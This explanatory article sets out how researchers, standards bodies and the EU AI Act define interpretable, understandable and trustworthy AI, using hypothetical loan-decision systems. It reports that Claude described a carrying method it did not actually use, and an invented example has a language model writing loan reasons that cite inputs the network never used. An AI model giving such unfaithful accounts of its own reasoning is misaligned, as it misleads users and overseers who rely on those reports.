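# Interpretable, understandable and trusted AI: what the terms mean and how to separate them

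## What the three terms are about

*Interpretable*, *understandable* and *trusted* each describe a relation between people and an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A model is interpretable if a stated audience can follow how it gets from its input to its output. A system is understandable to a person if they can come to grasp it well enough for a stated purpose, such as catching its mistakes. Trust is a person's attitude that a system will do what they depend on it to do, when the outcome is uncertain and relying on the system carries some risk. A trusted system is one that people do trust, rightly or wrongly, while a *trustworthy* system deserves trust for a stated task, whether or not anyone trusts it.

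These are working definitions, and all of them are disputed. Lipton (2016) found in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that many papers called models interpretable without defining the word, and that some used it as a synonym for *understandable*. The confusion matters in practice because a bank or hospital that has achieved one of these properties may believe it has achieved the others.

### How a trained network computes

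The problem was less acute with older programs. MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, used rules that people had written by hand and had a component for explaining its output (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, 2025). A neural network, the type of model behind today's chatbots, contains no such rules. It repeatedly multiplies numbers together and adds up the results.

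A toy network, invented here, scores loan applicants on monthly income in thousands and missed payments in the past year. The first of its two units multiplies income by 0.5 and missed payments by −0.8, then adds the products. The second does the same with −0.3 and 0.9. Each unit replaces a negative sum with zero. The output is twice the first unit's value minus the second's, and the network approves the loan if the output is positive. For an applicant with an income of 4 and two missed payments, the units' values are 0.4 and 0.6 and the output is 0.2, so the applicant gets the loan. With three missed payments, the values are 0 and 1.5 and the output is −1.5, so the applicant doesn't get the loan.

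The network's multipliers, which engineers call weights, start out as random numbers. A training procedure compares the network's output with a known outcome (here, whether a past borrower repaid), adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over many examples. Nobody wrote a rule about a third missed payment. Before training, there is nothing to find in the weights. IARDC, the body that regulates lawyers in Illinois, points out in an account of the technology that an untrained language model would complete "It was the best of times it was the" with words picked at random.

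A patient reader can check the toy network by hand, but large networks have billions of weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Joshua Batson, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, calls the inside of a model "just a bunch of numbers" in VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*. Even a researcher who has all the weights and can recompute any output exactly may be unable to say why the network produced it.

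### What people carry in their heads

People deal with a system through a mental model, an internal picture of how it works that they use to predict what it will do. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, add that people build this picture through interaction, and that prior knowledge and expectations shape it. The picture can leave out nearly everything about how the system works. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, give the example of a refrigerator, whose owner can use the controls without knowing thermodynamics but needs to be able to predict what would happen if she turned the dial.

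No mental model of a large network can match the network itself, because nobody can memorise billions of weights. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) assumes, without trying to prove it, a deeper mismatch in which people and machines sort the world into different concepts. On this view, even a network's concept of positive sentiment only partly matches the human one. The paper cites move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won the game. If a general idea lay behind the move, people have yet to work out what it was.

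The mismatch harms prediction less than one might expect. Popowski and colleagues showed 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, told them nothing about the algorithm, and asked which of two new posts it would place higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Participants were right 85% of the time when the ranking followed a single familiar idea that they and the algorithm applied in the same way, and 54% of the time otherwise. Simple code did not always make a ranking easy to predict. People could predict a large language model's ranking of posts by how factual they sounded, but did little better than chance on a ranking by the number of first-person pronouns, which a few lines of code can produce.

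A good score also does not prove that a participant understands the algorithm correctly. One participant scored 87% by ranking the post with fewer words first, although her algorithm ranked posts by likes, retweets and views, not length. The experiment used only political posts and a single short session, so it does not show what people work out over months of use.

In other cases, a false picture of a system has worse consequences than a wrong guess. Sanchez and colleagues describe a user who believes that a coding agent (a program that writes and edits software for a person) cannot read the files named in .gitignore, which lists what version-control software should skip. That user may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company.

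### Black boxes and explanations after the fact

A model is a black box to anyone who cannot follow how it gets from input to output. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) separates two causes. The model may be too complicated for any human to follow, or its owner may keep it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a person will be arrested again, seems to be a black box only because it is secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if the company published the model.

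*What is Interpretability?*, a glossary entry from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes black boxes as opaque even to experts. This description is too narrow for most purposes. *How the machine thinks*, an article on systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, lists technical illiteracy as a cause of opacity, alongside secrecy and the nature of machine learning. A formula that an accountant easily understands can be a black box to the applicant whose score it produces.

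The usual remedy is a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a separate method or the model produces afterward. Some methods rank the inputs by their influence on a decision. Others give a counterfactual, a change that would have reversed the decision, such as $200 more in income.

An explanation is faithful if it matches the computation that produced the output, and an explanation can look accurate without being faithful. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model, built to imitate the first, could reproduce most of its predictions with a rule about race, even though the first model never used race. She also argues that no explanation of a black box can be completely faithful, because a perfect one would equal the model and make it unnecessary. This argument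 is strong against a summary of a whole model but weaker against an account of one decision, which has much less to reproduce.

A model's explanation of its own output can also be unfaithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's model Claude added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths inside the network, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that determined its last digit. Claude gave the correct answer, but when asked for its method, it described the school procedure of carrying the one.

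### Who is asking

Whether a model is a black box, and whether an explanation of it is useful, depends on who needs to understand the model and for what purpose. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), where XAI stands for explainable AI, adopts a scheme of five parties. For a loan, the developer trains the model and the bank deploys it. The loan officer is the user, the applicant is the person affected, and a regulator supervises the bank.

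According to *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021), developers want to find and fix faults, people who use a system to help them make decisions want to know how far to trust it, and people affected by those decisions want to contest them or obtain different ones. Martens and colleagues add that regulators and auditors may demand rigorous documentation, which can conflict with the simplicity that users ask for. A table of each input's numerical contribution may be just what a developer wants but is close to useless to an applicant with no technical training.

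### Four ways to decide on a loan

The following example is hypothetical, including its people and figures. A bank wants to predict which loan applicants will repay. It considers a system trustworthy for this task if at least 85% of its predictions about new applicants are correct. A real bank should also require, for instance, that the errors not fall mainly on one group. One loan officer tries four systems.

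**The scorecard** has five rules. An applicant gets one point each for two years in the same job, no missed payment in the past year, debts below a third of income, three years at the same address, and a savings account. Three points are enough for approval, and the scorecard's decisions are correct 62% of the time. The officer can work out any case on paper, which is why she trusts the scorecard.

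The poor result is assumed, and real systems of this size can do well. Rudin reports that a list of three rules, using age, sex and earlier offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from a Florida county. Lipton notes that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for building its scores with logistic regression, a fairly simple statistical method.

**The silent network** gets 91% of new applicants right. It returns only "approve" or "decline". The officer can't see any reasons for its answers, so she does not trust it and overrules it whenever she disagrees.

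**The network with letters** is the same network, but the bank has added a language model that writes a paragraph of reasons for each verdict. The language model receives the application and the verdict but nothing from the network's computation. One applicant reads that his employment record was too short, although the network has no input for employment. Martens and colleagues describe almost exactly this fault, in an explanation that cites "employment stability" when the credit model never used it. The officer finds the letters convincing, believes that she now understands the system, and trusts it. She is right to trust it to sort applicants, since the verdicts are as good as before, but her trust in its reasons is misplaced. An applicant who stays in his job another year because of the letter may receive the same refusal.

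**The long rule list** has 400 rules in plain words. A computer checks them in order and applies the first one that fits the applicant. The list is right 90% of the time. The officer gave up reading at about the thirtieth rule. She cannot predict the list's decisions and does not trust it.

It is hard to say whether the list is interpretable. Lipton holds that an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network, and he distinguishes a model's total size from the work needed to make one prediction. An auditor can trace a single applicant through the list in an afternoon. But if rule 212 decides the case, the full reason includes that none of the 211 earlier rules applied.

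Rudin describes a form of model that avoids this for refusals. It declines a loan if any one of several hundred conditions holds, so a single condition, such as a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent accounts, is a complete reason. An approval still requires every condition to fail. The arrangement of the rules therefore matters as well as their number. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) warns that in decision trees, which sort cases through a series of branching questions, the path to a verdict can contain any number of conditions that the verdict did not need, even though researchers widely accept such models as interpretable.

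| System (invented) | Interpretable? | Does the officer understand it? | Does she trust it? | Trustworthy for sorting applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-rule scorecard | Yes | Yes | Yes | No (62% right) |
| Silent network | No | No | No | Yes (91% right) |
| Network with letters | No | No, though she believes so | Yes | Yes (91% right), but not for giving reasons |
| 400-rule list | To an auditor tracing one case; not to the officer | No | No | Yes (90% right) |

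The officer trusts the one untrustworthy system and distrusts two trustworthy ones. Her reactions are invented, and only experiments can show how often real people behave this way. No system in the table is both understood and trustworthy, but that is a result of which cases were chosen. A scorecard that reached 85% would have a yes in every column.

Interpretable and understood differ only in the last row, and only because an auditor has more time than a loan officer. They can differ more than this. After a year with the silent network, the officer might predict most of its verdicts, much as people in the experiment by Popowski and colleagues predicted a language model's rankings. She would then understand the network well enough to anticipate it, although neither she nor the developer could follow its arithmetic. She could still mispredict its verdict on an unfamiliar kind of applicant.

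## How researchers use the words

A bank that searched the research literature to learn whether its loan models were interpretable or trustworthy would get conflicting answers. Several research groups have reviewed that literature and tallied how other researchers use the words.

### What the reviews found

Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues (2022), in *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI*, tried to write one set of definitions for both technical and social scientists. In April 2021 they held an online round table with 18 invited experts. The resulting paper covers law, ethics, cognitive psychology, machine learning, symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules), sociology, labour rights and healthcare.

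Graziani and colleagues also compared the definitions in earlier machine-learning papers. They name six papers that treat *interpretable* and *explainable* as equivalent and eight that distinguish them, some by reserving *explainable* for models that need a post-hoc explanation. This count is unreliable, because they list Lipton's paper in their introduction among those that use the two words interchangeably and later among those that clearly separate them.

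The differences between fields were larger. Developers often call a system transparent if a person can see how its parts work and simulate them. In EU law, the word refers more to giving people meaningful information about the system's logic. Graziani and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car. A developer would think of the pistons and how they make up the engine, while a legislator would ask whether the driver knows how to start, stop and steer. They write that in sociology, interpretability must define a relationship of trust between human and machine. By that definition, a five-rule scorecard that nobody trusted would seem not to be interpretable, however easy it was to follow.

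They propose a common definition borrowed from logic, where interpreting a theory means translating it into another theory while keeping its theorems valid. They call an AI system interpretable if someone can translate its working principles and outcomes into language that people understand "without affecting the validity of the system". A post-hoc method may supply the translation. They also allow approximations that keep the system's validity "as much as possible", which sets no limit on how rough an approximation may be. They did not want to impose their taxonomy, and it has not ended the disagreement. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent.

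Research on trust has the same problem. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (2025), Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues searched the proceedings of two AI ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, from 2018 to 2025. They found 241 articles containing the word "trustworthiness", screened 235 and kept the 43 that dealt with it in substance. Three of the researchers independently classified a quarter of the papers. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was initially 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and rose to 0.91 after many discussions.

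The 43 articles connected trustworthiness with seven themes:

- transparency
- benchmarks, audits and compliance
- the human-like qualities that people perceive in a system
- ethics, including fairness
- wider effects on society, including regulation and accountability for harm
- reliability and technical robustness that justify relying on the system
- existing definitions, taken from research on organisations and automation or from standards bodies

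Mehrotra and colleagues see a basic tension between transparency and robustness. The bank's network, which is accurate but gives no explanations, would be trustworthy by the standard of reliability but not by that of transparency. They checked the 43 articles against an international standard's list of the dimensions of trustworthiness. Transparency was mentioned in 21 articles and reliability in only 3, although an article can discuss reliability under another name, such as accuracy.

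They also found that researchers confuse trust with trustworthiness when measuring them. Some articles used questionnaires about users' trust, or recorded how often users agreed with the system. These methods measure what users think and do, but can't establish whether the system deserves trust. In 34 of the 43 articles, the researchers did not explicitly verify or validate their account of trustworthiness.

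Mirabile, Corazza and Alonso-Moral (2026), in *Trust in human–AI collaboration in finance*, selected 114 papers from 430 records in the Scopus database. They grouped the papers into six clusters based on shared references, then read the five most influential papers in each. Those 30 papers describe trust in very different ways. In work on governance, trust results from transparency and accountability. In work on human-like financial agents, an apology can repair trust, and in work on chatbots, trust depends on whether the interface seems warm and competent. Research on blockchains, which are records that many computers check jointly, includes the idea of "trustless trust".

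Mirabile and colleagues had to define their terms before sorting these papers. They treat trust as a belief, reliance as behaviour that can occur with or without justified trust, and calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. They add that the trustee, whoever or whatever a person trusts, may be the AI system, the bank that uses it, the company that supplies it or the whole arrangement. Two papers can therefore both report on "trust in AI" when one is about customers' trust in a piece of software and the other is about trust in a bank.

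### Definitions that contradict each other

The reviews show that usage varies, but the contradictions are easier to see in individual papers. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) call understandability "the most essential concept in XAI". A model is understandable if people can grasp what it does without having its internal structure explained. A transparent model is understandable on its own. Interpretability is the level at which a model makes sense to a human observer. They call it passive, in contrast to explainability, which covers anything a model does to clarify how it works. Yet they also define interpretability, in their list of terms, as the ability to explain, which sounds active.

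Markus, Kors and Rijnbeek (2020), in *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care*, make explainability the broadest concept and divide it into interpretability and fidelity. An explanation is interpretable if it is compact and gives a single rationale that stays similar for similar cases. It has fidelity if it is correct and complete enough for someone to compute the output from the input. They see no practical need to distinguish comprehensibility, intelligibility and understandability from interpretability, so they do not treat the central concept of the 2019 paper as a separate idea. They also define interpretability as a property of the explanation, and present this as consistent with Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who had called it a characteristic of a model.

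In *What is Interpretable?*, Lahav, Mastronarde and van der Schaar (2018) divide interpretability into comprehensibility and trustworthiness, arguing that a model has little value if clinicians understand it but won't use it. By "trustworthy" they mean that users actually trust the model. They showed 14 doctors various combinations of facts about a neural network that predicted whether heart-failure patients would die within a year, and asked them to rate their confidence in it. The longest set of general information produced lower average confidence than some shorter ones. The sample was too small to establish this, but the definition oddly implies that telling doctors more about a model could make it less interpretable.

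Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Deep Learning*, use "trustworthy" differently, to describe the method that produces an explanation. A method is trustworthy in their sense if it properly reveals the model's rationale, regardless of whether the model's decisions are correct or what users think. This is close to what other researchers call faithfulness.

| Paper | How the concepts fit together | What "interpretable" describes | What "trustworthy" describes |
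|---|---|---|---|
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | Understandability is central; transparency, interpretability and comprehensibility all depend on it | A model | A goal that explanations may serve |
| Markus and colleagues | Explainability contains interpretability and fidelity; interpretability absorbs understandability | An explanation, which may be the model itself | A lawful, ethical and robust AI system |
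| Lahav and colleagues | Interpretability contains comprehensibility and trustworthiness | A model, for particular users | A model that its users trust |
| Li and colleagues | Interpretability and trustworthiness are separate; researchers need a trustworthy method to assess interpretability | A model | A method of explanation that is faithful |

These choices lead to different verdicts on the same system. The loan officer trusts the bank's network because of its letters, although they don't describe how it decides. Lahav and colleagues measured success by users' confidence, so by their test the letters would make the network more interpretable. Markus and colleagues would not call the network explainable, because the letters lack fidelity. Li and colleagues would call the method that writes the letters untrustworthy, but would not draw any conclusion about the network from that.

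### Why there is no consensus

Zhong attributes the differences largely to each discipline's own intuitions. The disagreement between lawyers and developers about transparency fits this explanation well. But it can't account for all the differences, because the 14 papers that split six to eight over *interpretable* and *explainable* all came from the machine-learning literature.

People also want explanations for different audiences and purposes. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, and respondents could name several goals. About 59% wanted to find patterns in data, the same share to enhance trust, and 53% to debug a model. Someone debugging a model needs an explanation that matches its computation, while someone who wants doctors to adopt a tool needs one the doctors accept. This may be why Li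 and colleagues care about faithfulness and Lahav and colleagues about confidence.

But one definition can serve different audiences. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues begin theirs with "Given a certain audience", so a system might meet it for a developer but not for a patient. Researchers concerned with the same audience can also disagree. Markus and colleagues and Lahav's group both wrote about AI for clinicians, but only one of them made trust a part of interpretability.

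Some of the mixing of understanding with trust goes back to the Explainable AI programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA formulated the programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha give its aim as systems that could be "understood and appropriately trusted by end users". Gunning's 2017 slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list questions that a user might put to a system, including "Why did you do that?" and "When can I trust you?"

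The word "appropriately" excludes trust in a system that doesn't deserve it. *Measure Utility, Gain Trust* (2020) credits the programme's announcement in 2016 with bringing the phrase "appropriate trust" into common use among researchers. But the abstract of Gunning, Vorm and colleagues' 2021 retrospective on the programme omits the qualifier, giving the goal as enabling users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Read literally, this would make an explanation a success if it persuaded people to trust a bad system. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) still adopts DARPA's framework and makes users' trust its primary objective, though it also describes the task as calibrating that trust.

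Lipton described the confusion in 2016, before research in DARPA's programme began, so DARPA did not start it. The programme's influence on definitions also looks limited. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) collected definitions from 100 articles that reported studies with users. In the definitions of explainable AI, "understand" occurred 15 times and "trust" 4 times. "Trust" was not among the main keywords in the definitions of *explanation* or *explainability*. Yet 20 of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed named trust as a goal. Researchers seem to connect understanding and trust more often in their goals than in their definitions.

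Researchers can also publish without defining the words. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model answer a fixed set of questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. The model classified 77% of the papers as proposing a new method and only 11% as formally defining what an explanation should achieve. The team checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22. The 11% excludes papers that define this aim in ordinary words, so the share that define it in some way is higher. Moshkovitz and colleagues also argue for more work on foundations, which gives them a reason to stress the lack of formal definitions.

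Reviews of trust research suggest that fields differ in how they define trust. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), a review of research on people and robots, found that ten articles, or 29%, did not define trust, and about as many wrote their own definition. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) reports that in information systems, which studies how organisations use computers, 20 of 24 papers built on an existing model of trust, though about half of the papers altered the model they used.

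The disagreement probably persists mainly because definitions are missing. If every paper defined its terms, differences between disciplines and purposes would still exist, but readers and reviewers would notice them.

### Whether several meanings do harm

Some researchers don't think the field needs a consensus. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of methods, says that researchers have no agreed technical definitions of the terms, but that "a fuzzy notion of what they mean is not a subject in dispute". It distinguishes interpretability from explainability but then uses the words interchangeably, as many papers do. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) gives some evidence of a shared rough meaning. In 10 of 15 interviews with people from industry and academia, interpretability meant understanding the model itself, including its internal workings.

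A more careful version of this view is that several meanings are harmless as long as each paper states its own. Physicists and lawyers both use the word "force" without trouble, and a definition that suits a hospital may not suit a laboratory. Moshkovitz and colleagues ask for little more when they recommend that a paper specify what it explains and to whom. Stated definitions help. Lahav and colleagues define "trustworthy", so an attentive reader won't take the doctors' ratings as evidence that the network is safe.

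The words often appear without their definitions. A hospital manager may read only that a model is "trustworthy", and a reviewer may group papers because they share a word. Graziani and colleagues describe Lipton's paper in two conflicting ways, which shows how easily even specialists lose track of the definitions.

If one paper calls a model *interpretable* and another calls it *explainable*, a reader can usually work out what each means from the method. Confusing *trusted* with *trustworthy* does more harm, because it turns a finding about users into a claim about the system. Defining the terms does not fix this if researchers then measure the wrong thing. Mehrotra and colleagues found researchers who assessed trustworthiness by measuring users' trust.

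### What a count of usage cannot settle

The reviews find papers by searching for words, so they miss work on the same idea under another name, and better counting would not fix this. Mirabile and colleagues searched for forms of "trust" but left out "reliance" and "confidence" to keep the concept precise. Markus and colleagues decided against a systematic search because they felt the terminology was too ill-defined for one.

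Counting every paper would not show which usage is right. Mirabile and colleagues state that their methods can't validate a definition or show that one approach is better than another. A count of eight papers against six is no reason to separate *interpretable* from *explainable*. A better reason would be that a model can have one property without the other, which researchers can only find out by examining models. Even if every paper on lending called a system trustworthy whenever loan officers trusted it, the bank's five-rule scorecard would still be wrong about 38% of applicants.

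## How standards and laws define the words

Since 2019, several standards bodies and legislatures have defined AI terms in documents that others follow. Their definitions also differ, partly because the documents have different purposes. Voluntary guidance helps a company organise its own checks, while a law determines what a regulator or court can demand of the company.

### "What", "how" and "why"

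The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* in January 2023. The framework distinguishes three properties by what they help people learn about a system. Transparency helps people learn what happened in the system. Explainability helps them learn how it reached a decision, and interpretability helps them learn why it did so and what the output means to the user. An earlier NIST report on the psychology of explanation, IR 8367, similarly distinguishes describing a mechanism from understanding what its output means.

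The toy network that scores loan applicants on income and missed payments illustrates the three answers. It turns down an applicant with an income of 4 and three missed payments. The answer to "what happened" is that the network received those two numbers and returned −1.5, and the bank refused the loan. The answer to "how" is the series of multiplications and additions that produced −1.5. The answer to "why" is that the network predicts he won't repay, and would have approved him if he had missed one fewer payment.

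The bank could give either of the last two answers without the other. For a network with billions of weights, the full arithmetic would be a complete answer to "how", but the applicant couldn't use it. Conversely, the bank could find the effect of one missed payment by changing the input and rerunning the network, without looking at any weights.

Computer scientists such as Rudin usually apply the word "interpretable" to a model, while NIST applies it to the meaning of a system's output. Under NIST's definition, a network whose workings nobody can follow might still produce interpretable outputs.

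The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define explainability differently from NIST. Their joint 2022 vocabulary for AI, ISO/IEC 22989, defines it as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way that people can understand. A note adds that explainability answers the question "Why?", which NIST assigns to interpretability. A bank that buys an "explainable" system could therefore expect an account of the mechanism under NIST's definition, but only a list of the main factors under the ISO/IEC definition.

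ISO/IEC TS 6254, a 2025 document from the same two bodies, covers explainability and interpretability together. It describes methods for meeting the needs of different groups, including policymakers and end users, at each stage of a system's life. TS stands for technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or when members can't yet agree on a full standard.

### Lists of what makes AI trustworthy

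Most official definitions of *trustworthy* are lists. In 2019 a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, under which AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, list the guidelines' seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy and data handling, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society, and accountability. Explainability is part of transparency in the guidelines.

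NIST's framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Most of these have a European counterpart, but NIST's list does not include societal well-being.

The second edition of the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* has since combined the two lists, defining trustworthy AI by the three European components followed by all of NIST's characteristics. The entry also extends trustworthiness to the processes and people involved in a system's life cycle. It doesn't specify whether a system needs every characteristic or what to do when two conflict.

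The bank's network, for instance, is reliable but not explainable. NIST's framework describes trade-offs as common and calls accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems undesirable. This means such systems can exist, but it doesn't settle whether one of them is trustworthy.

The first edition of the joint list, also from the EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council, does not attempt complete harmonisation and omits terms that legislators were still defining. The experts then asked for comments and received 34 contributions. Nobody commented on 24 of the 65 terms, which the experts took as evidence of an emerging consensus. This is weak evidence, since people may not comment on a definition they have no use for.

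The second edition's definition of an opaque system also conflicts with the idea that opacity depends on the audience. It applies when some feature of the system is unavailable or incomprehensible "to all stakeholders". Taken literally, this means that a formula its developer understands is not opaque, even if no applicant can make sense of it.

Another ISO/IEC specification, TS 5723 (2022), defines trustworthiness more briefly, as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Verification separates a trustworthy system from one that people merely trust. The loan officer who believed the network's invented letters expected true reasons, and a check would show that she was not getting them. But the definition depends on whose expectations count. The network meets the bank's expectation that at least 85% of predictions are correct, but an applicant who expects a reason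 gets none. A poor system would also meet stakeholders' expectations if they were too low.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Under the Act, the company that develops a system is the provider and the organisation that uses it is the deployer. In the loan example, the bank is the deployer, and it is also the provider if it built the network.

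Article 13 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers "to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". They must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy. Information that helps explain outputs is required only "where applicable".

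Article 13 of the EU AI Act concerns a system's output, much as NIST's definition of interpretability does. Two non-binding official texts go further. Recital 72, part of the statement of reasons at the front of the Act, calls for systems that enable deployers to understand how the systems work. The Commission's summary of Article 13 replaces "interpret" with "understand".

Lawyers could argue about whether the silent network satisfies Article 13. "Decline" is easy to interpret if it means the network predicts that the applicant won't repay, and the instructions could report the 91% accuracy. Yet an officer who sees no reasons can't tell which refusals to question, so she may be unable to use the output appropriately. The article requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency", which leaves regulators and courts to decide whether the network complies.

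Article 86 gives people such as the refused applicant a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The person can then demand that the deployer give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power supply, are exempt.

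Article 86 does not require the applicant to be able to follow the model's computation. The letters that cite an applicant's employment record as the reason, when the network never received that record, would presumably still violate the article because they misstate the main elements of the decision. The applicant would have trouble noticing the error, since the letters are clear and sound meaningful.

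An accurate explanation may be inadequate too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), citing the legal scholars Edwards and Veale, says that a correct account of which inputs mattered is not meaningful if the person can't use it to contest the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) uses credit scoring to argue that methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that "explanation" should have a broad meaning in law. A refused applicant may want to know whether the bank was entitled to refuse him, which a ranking of inputs can't show.

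The two articles also leave a practical gap between them, because the bank owes the explanation but the company that sold it the network may be the only one able to produce it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes documents that accompany a system's explanations and state their limitations. These documents could help deployers under both articles.

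The EU's older privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), may already cover the applicant. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, concludes that the article matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions concern those made solely by machine, so Article 86 may matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the network's help.

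### When the duties apply

The Act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 the EU delayed many of the duties for high-risk AI through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*). The stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities to enforce the rules. *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, shows the start date for Annex III systems moving from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, the start date moves from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

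| Rule | Who owes the information | Who receives it | What it concerns | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | The system's output and how to use it | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026, but see below |
| GDPR, Article 15 | Organisation handling the data | Person the data describes | The logic involved in an automated decision | 2018 |

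The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk until December 2027. It is unclear whether a refused applicant can use the right before then.

Some applicants may not get an explanation even after the new dates. Under the amended Article 111, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before those dates only if their design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, a private bank that started using its network in early 2027 and never changed it would not owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make such systems comply.

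### Whether the Act needs a theory of trust

One of the Act's stated aims is to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, but it does not define *trustworthy*. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, objects that the Act offers no analysis of what it means to trust an AI system. The Act refers to the 2019 guidelines, which take their definition of trust from a single earlier work. Trust is defined there as a set of beliefs about benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, as a willingness to depend on another party in a risky situation, or as both. The first two alternatives can conflict, since an officer who held all of those beliefs about a network but refused to depend on it would trust it by the first and not by the second.

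Wood adds that a single label hides important differences. He compares a weapon-targeting system that strikes reliably but ignores nearby civilians with one that strikes less reliably because of safeguards meant to protect them. He argues that it is a mistake to ask which is more trustworthy without specifying what people need to trust the system to do. Philosophers have developed fuller theories of trust that draw such distinctions.

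Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt make a different objection to the draft Act in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2023). They argue that the EU conflates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. After reviewing research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, they conclude that the EU's idea of trust is too simple and that it is uncertain whether the law can create public trust.

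An AI system can pose an acceptable risk without being trustworthy. For example, a regulator may accept a loan model's errors because lenders and most borrowers benefit from faster decisions, but an applicant from a group that the model often misjudges still has good reason not to depend on it.

Arguably, a law needs duties that someone can check more than it needs a theory of trust. An inspector can establish whether a provider tested its system and stated the accuracy in the instructions, but can't inspect a concept of trust. Ferrario and Hatherley's reading of the Act supports this view. They describe its requirements as a standard of "correct functioning" that serves as a regulatory proxy for trustworthiness. On their reading, a system counts as trustworthy in a particular setting to the extent that it keeps meeting explicit requirements fixed in advance.

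This argument supports the duties well but gives less support for calling the systems "trustworthy". The inspector would do the same work if the Act called them "compliant". Calling them "trustworthy" encourages people to trust them, and whether they should depends on how well the requirements match what those people need from the system.

### Outside checks in place of explanations

A law can also try to give people grounds for trust without explaining anything to them. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes this approach by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, starting in 2028. It is the first US state law to require such audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

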